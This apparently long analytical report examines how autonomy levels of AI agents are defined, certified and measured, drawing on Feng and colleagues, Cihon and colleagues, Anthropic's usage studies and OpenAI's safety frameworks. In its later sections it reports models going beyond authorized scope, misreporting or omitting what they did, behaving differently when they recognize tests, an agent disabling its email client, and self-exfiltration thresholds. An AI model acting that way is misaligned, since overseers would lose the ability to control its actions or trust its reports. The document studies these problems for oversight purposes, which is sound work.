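Set-up A is clearly at the operator level, but B is harder to place. B's employee approves every change, which doesn't match Feng and colleagues' approver level, where the agent consults the person only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. Approval before every action is a control of the operator level. But an operator is supposed to do the planning, and in B the system may read the code, work out a plan and draft the whole repair. If the employee can also rewrite the drafts and take over halfway, B has much in common with the collaborator level. B's level depends on details of the editor that the phrase "a person approves every change" leaves out.

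A small change would move C and D out of the observer level. If the overnight software let the system pause and leave a question for the morning, the employee would be an approver, though a slow one. C and D share a level in either case, so the level has to come with a description of the environment, just as a car's level comes with a domain.

Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. If the overnight system in D consists of a supervising agent and a helper that may not edit anything until the supervisor approves, the helper is at the operator level, the lowest, although no human is awake. Anyone who quotes a level for part of a system should therefore say whose involvement it describes. Otherwise, an assessor who finds "Level 1" beside every helper might conclude that people are running the billing repair by hand.

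### Certificates for a specification and an environment

Feng and colleagues commit to a definite unit when they propose autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its technical specification (such as its model, prompts and tools) and its operating environment. A third party would issue it, perhaps a government institute, a nonprofit or a private company.

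To obtain a certificate, the developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. The autonomy case is modelled on the safety case, which uses evidence to argue that a system is safe in a given context. The certifying body runs its own private tests and either issues the certificate or asks the developer for a new version. Other developers and agents can read the certificate in the agent's metadata. Someone assembling a team of agents could use it to avoid choosing only Level 1 agents, which would all wait for instructions.

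A change to an agent's specification or environment can alter how the agent deals with its user and so invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues give the example of adding a tool that can manipulate a database, which creates new occasions for asking approval. The developer then repeats the certification procedure, though more quickly if the update is minor.

Under this scheme, a certificate for set-up C would not cover set-up D, because the environment has changed from a disposable machine to the live billing system. The company would need a new certificate. It would show the same level, so the benefit is that someone has to review the set-up again.

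Tying a certificate to a configuration creates two practical problems. First, the developer is responsible for renewal, but in the billing case the customer pastes in the keys, perhaps without telling anyone, and the developer can't renew a certificate for a change it doesn't know about. Second, many products let users change modes in the middle of a session. Codex's prompt includes its approval rules, so on a strict reading each change of mode alters the specification, and a user could void the certificate with a keyboard shortcut. If the certificate instead covers the product with all its modes, it has to state the highest level that any mode reaches. For a product with a mode that skips permission prompts, that level is at or near the top, which doesn't help a company that uses only the cautious mode.

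A certificate for each mode would deal with the second problem if the software also recorded which mode was on. It would help with the first only if the software could detect new credentials and connections and automatically suspend the certificate.

Some autonomy cases would also be much easier to make than others. If the scaffold forces a stop before every edit, as in B, a certifier can read the code and confirm that no edit takes effect without an answer. At the consultant level, the agent decides when to ask, so a certifier can only run the agent on samples of work and estimate how it will behave on the rest. SAE International has concluded that complete testing is impossible even for cars, where the task is always the same.

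### What an assisted evaluation measures

Feng and colleagues also ask how a certifier could find out an agent's level. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent works through a benchmark with a standby user, human or AI, who can help when the agent requests it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the agent with no help. If it reaches a pass mark T, rate it Level 5.
2. If it falls short, let the user give Level 4 help, such as approvals and rejections. If that isn't enough, move to Level 3 help, and so on, until the agent reaches T.
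3. Use the record of what the user did to assign the level.

The evaluation may take five rounds, so an evaluator can start at the expected level and go up or down. The result is the least user involvement with which the agent passes. This can differ widely from the involvement the developer designed the agent for, which is the basis of the paper's own definition of autonomy.

Suppose evaluators test two invented agents on 20 repair tasks and set T at 80%, or 16 tasks. The editor agent uses a strong model and, as shipped, waits for approval before every change, as in B. The overnight agent uses a weak model and, as shipped, runs with live credentials and never asks anyone, as in D.

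| Help available | Editor agent passes | Overnight agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 6 |
| Approvals and answers when stuck | Not needed | 9 |
| Advice during the work | Not needed | 13 |
| User shares the work | Not needed | 17 |
| **Level from the test** | **5** | **2** |
| **Level by design** | **1 or 2** | **5** |

The two methods rank the agents in opposite orders. A company that relied on the test would believe that the overnight agent works alongside a person, when it works on the billing database unsupervised and fails 14 of 20 tasks. The company would also believe that nobody supervises the editor agent, which needs permission for every edit.

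To run this test, the evaluators had to change the design that each agent's level is supposed to describe. They switched off the editor agent's approval prompts so that it could work alone. With the prompts on and nobody answering, it would have passed none of the tasks, and the test would have measured the effect of the prompts. The overnight agent is an observer-level agent, which gives users no way to help, so the evaluators had to build one.

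The rating also depends on where the evaluators set the pass mark, T. At 40%, the overnight agent needs approvals and answers to pass, so it is rated Level 4. At 30%, the same agent passes without help and is rated Level 5. The procedure also assumes that more help never makes the results worse, but help can do so when the user can't follow the work. An agent would reach the pass mark sooner with a patient expert on standby than with a novice, so the rating partly depends on the helper.

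Part of the trouble may be that Feng and colleagues first write that an evaluation should measure the involvement an agent *requests*, and then that it should find the minimum involvement the agent *needs*. The editor agent requests a great deal of involvement but needs none. To measure requests, evaluators could leave each agent as its developer ships it, have the standby user answer only when asked, and count the questions. They would then report the pass rate as a separate result.

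The procedure is useful, as Feng and colleagues mention, for helping a developer who wants a certificate decide which level to apply for. An assisted evaluation shows the highest level at which the agent still works well enough, and the developer can choose that level or a lower one. The result would have given the overnight agent's owner a reason not to run it overnight. Used this way, the procedure measures ability to limit a design decision, much like the capability rating in the ExxonMobil procedure.

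### Rating the code without running the agent

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) assess an agent's design directly. They read its orchestration code, the part of the scaffold that routes the model's inputs and outputs, without running the model. This costs little, and a dangerous agent can do no damage during the assessment. They score five attributes as lower, middle or higher in autonomy. Two, actions and environment, concern impact, and the other three concern oversight.

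Three researchers scored ten applications that developers had built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agent systems. The table gives the number of applications at each score and the researchers' agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Attribute | Lower | Higher | Applications at lower / middle / higher | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
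| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Open access to the internet and the host machine | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of agent interactions | No set end to the interactions | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 |
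| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 |

Overall agreement was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial, but agreement on actions was only 0.30. They explain that an application's developers may write their own tools or use a second framework, so the AutoGen code doesn't show everything the system can do. The sample is small, and the low agreement on actions is a particular problem for distinguishing C from D, because those set-ups differ only in what the system can reach. Credentials that someone supplies when the run starts would not appear in the code.

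The scores form a profile for each application. GPT-Academic always consults its user but can run arbitrary code with open access to its environment, while AutoTx never consults its user but has only ready-made tools and works inside a protective container. Averaging the scores into one number would hide that people control GPT-Academic mainly by answering its questions and AutoTx mainly by restricting what it can reach.

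#### Always, at termination or never

To score human-in-the-loop, Cihon and colleagues look mostly at one AutoGen setting, which has three possible values for each agent. With "always", the agent asks for a person's input after every step. With "terminate", it continues until the command to finish, then asks the person whether to finish. With "never", it doesn't wait for anyone once it has started.

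Even this simple setting needs interpretation. An agent set to "always" may continue after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply, so the strictest value doesn't guarantee that a person has seen anything. An application can also have one agent that talks to the user and many others running under it on "never". The code then does include a person in the loop, but that person doesn't see most of the work.

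The scoring rule puts such mixtures in the middle, but the published scores don't quite follow it. According to Cihon and colleagues, Dream Team and GraphRAG each have one agent that involves a person, while the agents that carry out the work don't. Yet GraphRAG received one of the lower scores and Dream Team one of the higher ones. Perhaps this is because the person in such applications may be the main source of input or only a fallback, but the rule as written doesn't distinguish the two.

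Some of the applications were platforms. AutoGen Studio and Composio let users build agents with different degrees of autonomy, so their code sets a range and users' choices determine the level within it. Code inspection works best when the code fixes the configuration. Most of the ten developers kept AutoGen's defaults, so a framework's defaults largely determine how much autonomy its applications have. Composio was an exception and consistently overrode the default that runs code inside a container.

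Feng and colleagues accept reading the code as a preliminary check but rightly object that it misses how the agent and user interact. Still, for an agent whose scaffold enforces approval requirements, the code is better evidence of the design than a benchmark score could be.

### One session, several levels

An agent might need approval after each mouse click, or only after it has tried several tools for finding information. Cihon and colleagues can't say in which case the agent is more autonomous without knowing more about the actions that require approval.

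Counting the actions a system takes without approval doesn't help much in assigning a level to a session. Suppose a system makes 200 tool calls in each of two sessions. In the first, it reads files 150 times without asking and proposes 50 edits, which the employee approves. In the second, the employee approves 190 mouse clicks, but 10 database commands run without approval, and one of them deletes the billing table. The system acted without approval in 75% of calls in the first session and 5% in the second. By that measure the first session was far more autonomous, although the system changed nothing in it without the employee's consent.

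Under J3016, features that share one driving system run one after another, so a trip is a sequence of levels. In an agent's session, several rules apply at once because the scaffold decides on each call separately. The session therefore has no single level at any moment unless all the rules agree. A list of the rules for each kind of action is more informative than one level. For example, reads might need no approval, edits one person's approval, and commands on the live database approval from a second person.

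Giving every action its own level would miss risks that come from combining actions. Reading customer records may be harmless, and so may sending a request to an outside website, but a system that may do both freely can copy the records to a stranger. To reflect that risk, a rating has to cover the whole set of rules on what the system may do, just as the carmakers' rule covers everything a driver can engage at once.

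The most useful unit is therefore the configuration, meaning one deployment for as long as all its parts stay the same. If the employee approves each edit until six, then lets the software accept edits automatically, and at seven turns off all prompts and goes home, the session contains three configurations. If the table disappears at two in the morning, investigators need to know which rules applied then, and an average over the session would describe none of the three. A product has a range of configurations, which its vendor can publish, including the most independent mode a customer can select.

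The definition of "the same configuration" needs some tolerance. If every new line in the file of standing rules and every update to the scaffold created a new configuration, a company would have to reassess so often that it would soon stop. A workable rule would require a new assessment when a change adds a tool, a credential or a connection, removes a point of approval, or replaces the model. Smaller changes could wait for a periodic check. Some of them will matter, since a reworded instruction can change when a model stops to ask, so this rule gives up some accuracy in order to be one that people will follow.

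### When approval is a formality

The description of set-up B is the same whether the employee reads every edit or accepts it without looking. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of the approver level. They add that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit a disengaged user by gradually getting approval for riskier actions.

How to rate such a session depends on whether the level records granted or exercised independence. J3016 defines a person's role by what the design expects, whatever the person does, so by that standard the session still counts as B. That is right for granted independence, since the company did provide for a person's decision. It is wrong for exercised independence, because if nobody considers the edits, the system is in practice working alone, with a slight delay before each step. Data on how people actually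 approve actions can help show how far granted and exercised independence differ, but a configuration file can't.

Session records can't fully show whether an employee's approvals are an effective check. An employee who accepted all 400 edits in a month may have been careless, or the edits may have been good. If reviewers later check a sample and estimate that 2% were faulty, about 8 bad edits went through, which suggests that the approvals were catching little. The company could also plant a few faulty edits in an isolated copy and count how many the employee rejects.

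Feng and colleagues make a point about safety policies that applies here too. Suppose a policy treats a Level 5 agent as more dangerous than a Level 4 agent because only the Level 5 agent can earn money entirely by itself. If the Level 4 agent needs just one click to do the same, the risks are similar. The click reduces the risk only if the person might refuse, knows enough to judge, and has time to do so before the action takes effect. An approval step that meets none of these conditions lowers the level but shouldn't lower anyone's estimate of the risk.

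## How model, user and product each shape independence in use

A company that sells an agent can see when its customers approve actions, interrupt the agent or leave it alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of such interactions and concludes that the independence agents exercise is "co-constructed" by the model, the user and the product. In the earlier notation, the model is m, and the product supplies the scaffold s along with default permissions and approval rules. The user can change those defaults and chooses the job and the environment.

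### What Anthropic measured

The data come from Claude Code and Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to reach Claude. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the company's researchers can follow a session from beginning to end. They can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same agent session, so for the API they studied a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls.

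The main measure for Claude Code is the length of a turn, which runs from when the system starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has barely changed. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

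Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because it depends on speed. One of its models has a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly, so a turn consisting of 45 minutes of generation would take 18 minutes, without the user being any more involved.

Anthropic used Claude to judge whether a person took part in each action, because privacy constraints prevent staff from inspecting the records. Where staff could check, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found a human where there was none. The API figures are therefore upper bounds on involvement. In the sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. An agent that makes a thousand calls counts a thousand times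 as much in this sample as an agent that makes one, so the percentages describe activity, not the typical deployment.

Claude also scored each API call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications, the nearest match to set-up D, averaged 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. Routine checks on a system's health averaged 8.0 and 1.1. These scores describe a call as it reaches Anthropic, so the classifier can't detect whether the customer has someone review the result afterwards or whether the "live" application is a simulation.

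### What users change

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the system act without asking, in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the system more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic explains both trends as a change in how users supervise the system as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the system run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene, and should not require a person to approve every action.

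The explanation is plausible, but the averages don't establish it. The two trends could come from different users. If half the experienced users never interrupted and the other half interrupted in 18% of turns, the average would still be 9%, and the first half might not be watching at all. The curves also cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. These users may have trusted the system more from the start. Anthropic acknowledges another possibility, that experienced users interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

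Users also interrupt AI systems for reasons other than safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the system was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help.

On the API, people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. In Claude Code, however, questions and interruptions become more common as tasks get harder. The findings may differ because they use different units of measurement. A job with 100 tool calls and five questions involves the user more often than a job with four calls and one question, but in a smaller share of its calls.

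### When the system stops to ask

Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also asks more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic gives the most common reasons, as Claude classified them:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
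| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Anthropic describes these stops as Claude limiting its own autonomy, which a footnote defines as seeking guidance when the system could have continued independently. Some of the stops don't fit that definition. A system without the password for the billing database can't continue, so its request for the password reflects its permissions. A system that could repair the export in two ways and asks which the employee prefers does fit, because it could have picked one. The total number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how inclined the model is to defer.

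Anthropic suggests that the pattern shows some calibration, with the system asking more when it has more reason to be uncertain. It also warns that the questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moments, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before making changes, may affect them. The figures show that stops initiated by the system are a large part of how independence works in practice. They do not compare models, so they do not show how many of those stops would disappear if a different model ran in the same product.

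Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks and encourages other developers to do the same. This training changes the weights, so it stays with the model in any scaffold, unlike an approval prompt.

### What the default setting does

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. Anthropic notes that part of the rise in auto-approval may therefore come from users learning where the setting was and matching it to preferences they already had.

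Recent versions start terminal sessions in Auto mode instead, so a new user who keeps the default settings now starts out giving the model more independence than a new user did in 2025, even if the model is the same. The study ended too early to show how this change affected behavior, so the 20% figure describes an older version of the product.

The study supports the claim that all three factors matter, but it can't show how much each contributes, because Anthropic observed ordinary use, in which models, users and software all changed at once. Anthropic could run two experiments to separate the effects of the default and the model. The first would randomly assign new users to two different defaults with the same model, and the second would change the model but keep the default the same. Differences in turn lengths and questions would then show the effect of each change, at least for those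 users and tasks.

### The argument for a deployment overhang

Anthropic infers from its data that there is a "deployment overhang", in which "the autonomy models are capable of handling exceeds what they exercise in practice". The argument runs as follows:

1. The longest turns nearly doubled in about three months.
2. They lengthened smoothly, although Anthropic released new models during that time. If capability alone were responsible, turn length should have jumped with each release.
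3. So other things contributed, such as growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product. Existing models could therefore already have worked for longer than users let them.

An increase that came entirely from better models could also look fairly smooth, which weakens step 2. Anthropic plotted a seven-day rolling average, which spreads any jump over a week. Users also don't all switch models on release day, and they may need weeks to discover what a new one can do.

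The decline after mid-January is better evidence that turn length depends on more than the model. Anthropic notes that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returning from the holidays may have replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work. It doesn't suggest that its models got worse.

Step 3 also needs evidence that the longer turns achieved something, since a model can run for 45 minutes without doing useful work. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, its own staff's success on their hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is encouraging, though Claude judged both the difficulty and the success. But it doesn't show an overhang, which requires that the August system would have done as well with 3.3 interventions as it did with 5.4. If the models, the product and the staff's skill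 improved together, people may have intervened less because less help was needed.

Companies that sell agents stand to gain from this conclusion, because it implies that customers should delegate more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, promote a similar story. Their commercial interest is a reason to want a direct test of the claim, though it doesn't make the claim false.

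Such a test would take sessions in which people approved or corrected the agent's actions, replay the same jobs on isolated copies without human help, and count the correct results. If 70 of 100 replays succeeded, human involvement would, in hindsight, have been unnecessary in those 70 cases. Whether that counts as an overhang depends on how much harm the other 30 failures would do. A company might accept 30 failures on invented billing records, but on the live database it would have good reason to keep its approvals, even though most of them turned out to be unnecessary.

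### Why nobody can subtract 42 minutes from five hours

Anthropic compares its Claude Code figures with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes, but this gap does not necessarily mean that people leave more than four hours of available autonomy unused.

METR's five hours is human working time, while Claude Code's 42 minutes is how long the system ran. If Claude Code worked seven times as fast as a person, it would need about 43 minutes for a five-hour task, which would explain the gap between the two figures. If it worked only twice as fast, it would need two and a half hours.

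Knowing the speed would still not make the figures comparable. A turn is only part of a session, so a user who answers one question halfway through a long job splits it into two shorter turns. The 99.9th percentile also describes the longest uses, whether or not they succeeded, whereas METR's figure marks the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. Few companies would accept a 50% success rate in unattended work. If β in METR's curve is 1, a model with a five-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of about 16 minutes at 95%.

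Anthropic says in its main text that its metrics and METR's are not directly comparable, and in a footnote that it does not attempt to reason across them. Yet the main text also says that together they suggest people give models less latitude than they can handle. The footnote's position is safer, because each set of results can be informative about its own subject, but the difference between them doesn't measure anything.

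### Does the overhang put autonomy back into the model?

Another footnote, early in the study, describes autonomy as an emergent characteristic of a deployment rather than "a fixed property of a model or system". But the definition of the overhang then refers to the autonomy that models "are capable of handling", which sounds like a quantity belonging to each model.

The two statements can be reconciled. A model may have a lasting ability to handle a certain amount of freedom, even though the deployment grants that freedom. On this reading, the overhang is the gap between how much independence a model can handle and how much it exercises. Only the independence it exercises is autonomy in the footnote's sense.

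But "capable of handling" leaves out what the model has to handle and how often it may fail. The model in the billing case might handle an unsupervised night in set-up C, where a mistake ruins only invented records, but be unfit for the same night in D. A claim that a model can handle four hours of autonomy should therefore include the tasks, the scaffold, the environment and the acceptable error rate. The phrase then describes a relation between a model and a kind of deployment, instead of the fixed property rejected in the footnote.

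### Later data and an independent study

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the model. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

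A session can therefore have high independence in execution and low independence in planning. The number of actions the system took per prompt also depended on who planned. It averaged about 10, but was about 8 where users made over 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 where the model made over 80% of the planning decisions.

In these data, a prompt from a novice at the task set off about 5 actions, and one from an expert about 12. In a regression that held constant the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up a five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. The four steps from novice to expert compound to about 41%, far less than the raw difference of 140%. Most of the raw gap therefore seems to reflect other differences between the sessions, but some of it remains among users of the same model family.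 Claude rated expertise from the transcripts, partly by how precisely people framed their instructions, so the ratings are not an independent measure of skill.

Both accounts of Claude Code leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. They therefore describe sessions like those in set-up B much better than the overnight runs in C and D, where independence is likely to be greatest.

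Evidence from outside the companies is thinner. Anthropic cites a survey by Pan and colleagues (2025), which found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents very wide permissions and ran them around the clock on isolated virtual machines for two weeks, while twenty researchers interacted with them and tried to make them fail. Two of the agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. The agents had email accounts, unrestricted command-line access and no limits on their tools. The software, OpenClaw, also woke them every half hour to check whether anything needed doing.

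The agents had a lot of independence but rarely used it to pursue goals by themselves. They usually asked their human operators for detailed instructions, and one did so even after its operator had told it to act autonomously. People initiated most of the actions. Software faults explain part of this, since scheduled tasks often failed to start. But even after repairing the set-up, Shapira and colleagues did not see the agents organize their own work without explicit instructions.

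The agents asked questions often but still acted unsafely. One had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it disabled its whole email client and did not reliably check that the secret was gone. Shapira and colleagues place the agents at level 2 of roboticist Reuth Mirsky's six-step scale because the agents could carry out sub-tasks but could not reliably recognize when to hand control to a person, an ability that begins at level 3. A rating based on the agents' permissions would have put them near the top.

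### Instructed and enforced limits

OpenClaw's agents could edit the files that held their own operating instructions, so an agent could remove a limit its owner had written there, such as "never delete email".

An instructed limit is one the model is told to respect. An enforced limit is one the surrounding software imposes. The billing case allows both:

| What the company wants | Instructed limit | Enforced limit |
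|---|---|---|
| No changes to customer records | A sentence in the prompt | A database account that can only read that table |
| No contact with outside services | A rule in the standing instructions | A machine without a network connection |
| No deletion without consent | An instruction to ask first | Software that holds each deletion until a person answers |

A limit given to the model as an instruction works only if the model follows it, whereas a limit enforced by sound software works even when the model outputs a forbidden command. Some systems combine the two. For example, software can require a review of each action, while a second model acting as the reviewer decides which actions go through.

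Enforced limits are often too coarse for what people want. For example, an employee may want the system to correct the dates in a table without changing the prices. A simple permission to write to the table would allow both, so the company has to either build a special tool or rely on the instruction. This is why developers care how well a model follows instructions even when they also use sandboxes.

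### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model didn't quite meet the bar for "staying within scope and authorization" or for how it reported its work to users (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back and, in some tests, failed to disclose accurately what it had done.

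Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the model's progress against what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where a model stops before completing the task. Jain said it is difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. If a password is missing, for example, a lazy system gives up, a well-behaved one asks for it, and an overeager one looks for another way in. Training against laziness may make a model more overeager.

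Inaccurate reports matter even when the model stays within every limit. An employee who lets the system run overnight and reads its summary in the morning has no other routine check, and an experienced user who watches instead of approving also relies on what the system reports. OpenAI states that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, according to passages the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

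### Does this make the level a property of the model?

There is a good case that staying within limits is a property of the model, and OpenAI tests its models for it. OpenAI's model safety report *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate headings for "Obeying Restrictions", "Respecting Auto-Review" and "Respecting Warnings". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without OpenAI's production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. If the test conditions were otherwise alike, the difference came from the model.

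The true violation rate may be higher than results like the 0% suggest. No violations in 100 runs, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. OpenAI also reports, as thezvi notes, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test may exceed its limits more often in a customer's system.

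A company's other safeguards also matter. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported security incidents in which test versions of their models accessed outside platforms. OpenAI built its scope test in response to one of them, and says in *Path to Astra* that it believes, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented that incident. If so, the same model would have stayed within its limits in a different set-up. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment, which comes from the model's training, the "primary lever" and describes monitoring as an additional layer. But Bloomberg reports that when OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, it first cut off their internet access, an enforced limit that doesn't depend on how well the model follows instructions.

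These cases support claims about how often the model tends to go beyond its instructions under stated conditions, but they do not support assigning it an autonomy level. What GPT-6.1 Astra could do with the same tendency would depend on the access it had, as with the deletion command in the billing case.

The cases do change how to describe a grant. If an employee writes "leave the customer table alone" but supplies credentials that can delete it, a model that deletes the table has exceeded its authorization, even though the set-up didn't prevent the deletion. An assessor who records only the instruction will understate granted independence. The record should list the enforced limits, the instructed limits and the evidence that this particular model keeps to the instructed ones.

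Even a good compliance rate may not be enough for work that repeats. If a model breaks an instruction in 2% of overnight runs, a company that runs it every night can expect about seven violations a year. At 0.1%, the chance of at least one violation in a year is still about 31%, if the nights are independent.

Whether an enforced limit holds depends on the limit and the model. A limit that holds against a weak model may fail against a strong one. But the same strong model may get past a badly configured sandbox and remain confined on a machine with no network connection, so the model alone doesn't determine how independent the system is. An evaluator therefore has to test the limit with the model that will run behind it, and test it again when the company replaces that model.

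## Where laws and company safety policies attach autonomy

Company safety policies mostly rate models, perhaps because a company that releases a model has to choose safeguards before most customers have chosen their permissions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such policies, and the first common component it identifies is the capability threshold, a point at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. Laws also have to cover what happens once a system is in use, so they attach autonomy to a wider range of things.

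### OpenAI's "Model autonomy"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction and "Model autonomy". OpenAI included autonomy because it would let people run large-scale misuse operations that adapt to changes and evade attempts to shut them down, and because a model would need it to copy itself out of the company's control, improve itself or acquire resources.

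| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when someone explicitly instructs it |
| Medium | Complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, such as a rented cloud server; or, with basic scaffolding, do well-specified coding tasks on a small test codebase |
| High | Do open-ended, novel machine-learning work in a production codebase that would be a significant step toward self-improvement |
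| Critical | Survive and replicate profitably with minimal instruction; or escape under current security; or conduct AI research with no human involvement |

Each level describes what the model can do, so the scale is close to a capability ceiling. OpenAI planned to test the "worst known case" it could build, using prompts tailored to the task and versions of the model fine-tuned for a particular misuse. A model rated Medium this way would be Medium in all four billing set-ups, because the level doesn't depend on whether anyone approves the model's actions, which credentials it holds or how long it runs.

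Two clauses do depend on something besides the model. Part of the Medium level specifies "basic scaffolding", so it measures what the model can do with one kind of scaffold. The Critical level includes a model that can "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security". If OpenAI hardened its servers, a model could stop meeting that clause with no change to its weights, and a competitor with weaker security might have to rate the same weights as Critical.

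OpenAI also scored each model before and after mitigations. It would deploy a model only if the score after mitigations was Medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that score was High or lower. Both scores came from running the same evaluations on different versions of the model. An approval step in a customer's code editor would therefore lower the score only if the evaluators had included that step in the test.

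The score before mitigations determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model against theft. A capability ceiling is the right measure for that decision, because a thief with the weights can build any scaffold and remove every approval step.

Several thresholds outside the "Model autonomy" category also depended on a model working unaided. In cybersecurity, a model reached High if, with tools, it could develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets "without human intervention". In the weapons category, a model reached Critical if, when connected to equipment, it could complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle, also "without human intervention".

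### What replaced it in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* replaced its tracked category "Model autonomy" with three categories. AI Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, so OpenAI measures it for each covered deployment and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. Long-range Autonomy and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation became Research Categories, which have no High or Critical thresholds, because OpenAI considered its accounts of how they would lead to harm too immature.

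Long-range Autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a sequence of actions long enough to complete something like a serious cyberattack "without being directed by a human". To show that it meets this definition, a model has to complete the whole sequence in a test. A person can be involved without directing the model. If someone clicks "accept" at every step but chooses none of the steps, the model arguably works without direction, even though its deployment has an approval rule as strict as set-up B's.

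The definition covers ability but not inclination. In the same table, OpenAI defines two other Research Categories, underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards, in terms of "ability and propensity". The definition of Autonomous Replication and Adaptation applies whether the model acts on instructions or "at its own initiative". The framework counts a model's disposition to defer elsewhere but not in the two autonomy categories, so a model that always consults its user and one that never does would get the same result in both if they were equally able.

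A model reaches the High threshold for AI Self-improvement if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with the researchers' situation in 2024. An assistant takes direction, so a model could reach this threshold while people supervise all of its work. The threshold also depends on how OpenAI uses the model, since a capable model that nobody uses has no impact. Benchmark scores can only suggest that a model has reached the threshold, and direct evidence would have to come from the researchers' output.

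OpenAI's Critical level is "fully automated AI R&D". OpenAI would recognize it by either a superhuman research agent or the company's own pace of progress. The second sign is an improvement as large as the one between its models o1 and o3 in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. This sign measures the progress of the whole research organization, so some of the acceleration could come from more computing power or better staff.

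#### How deployment enters the 2025 framework

OpenAI tests with the best scaffolds available, the highest settings and, if necessary, a version of the model that rarely refuses. It regards any single result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds keep improving. Its policy thus accounts for the evaluators' difficulty in establishing a maximum.

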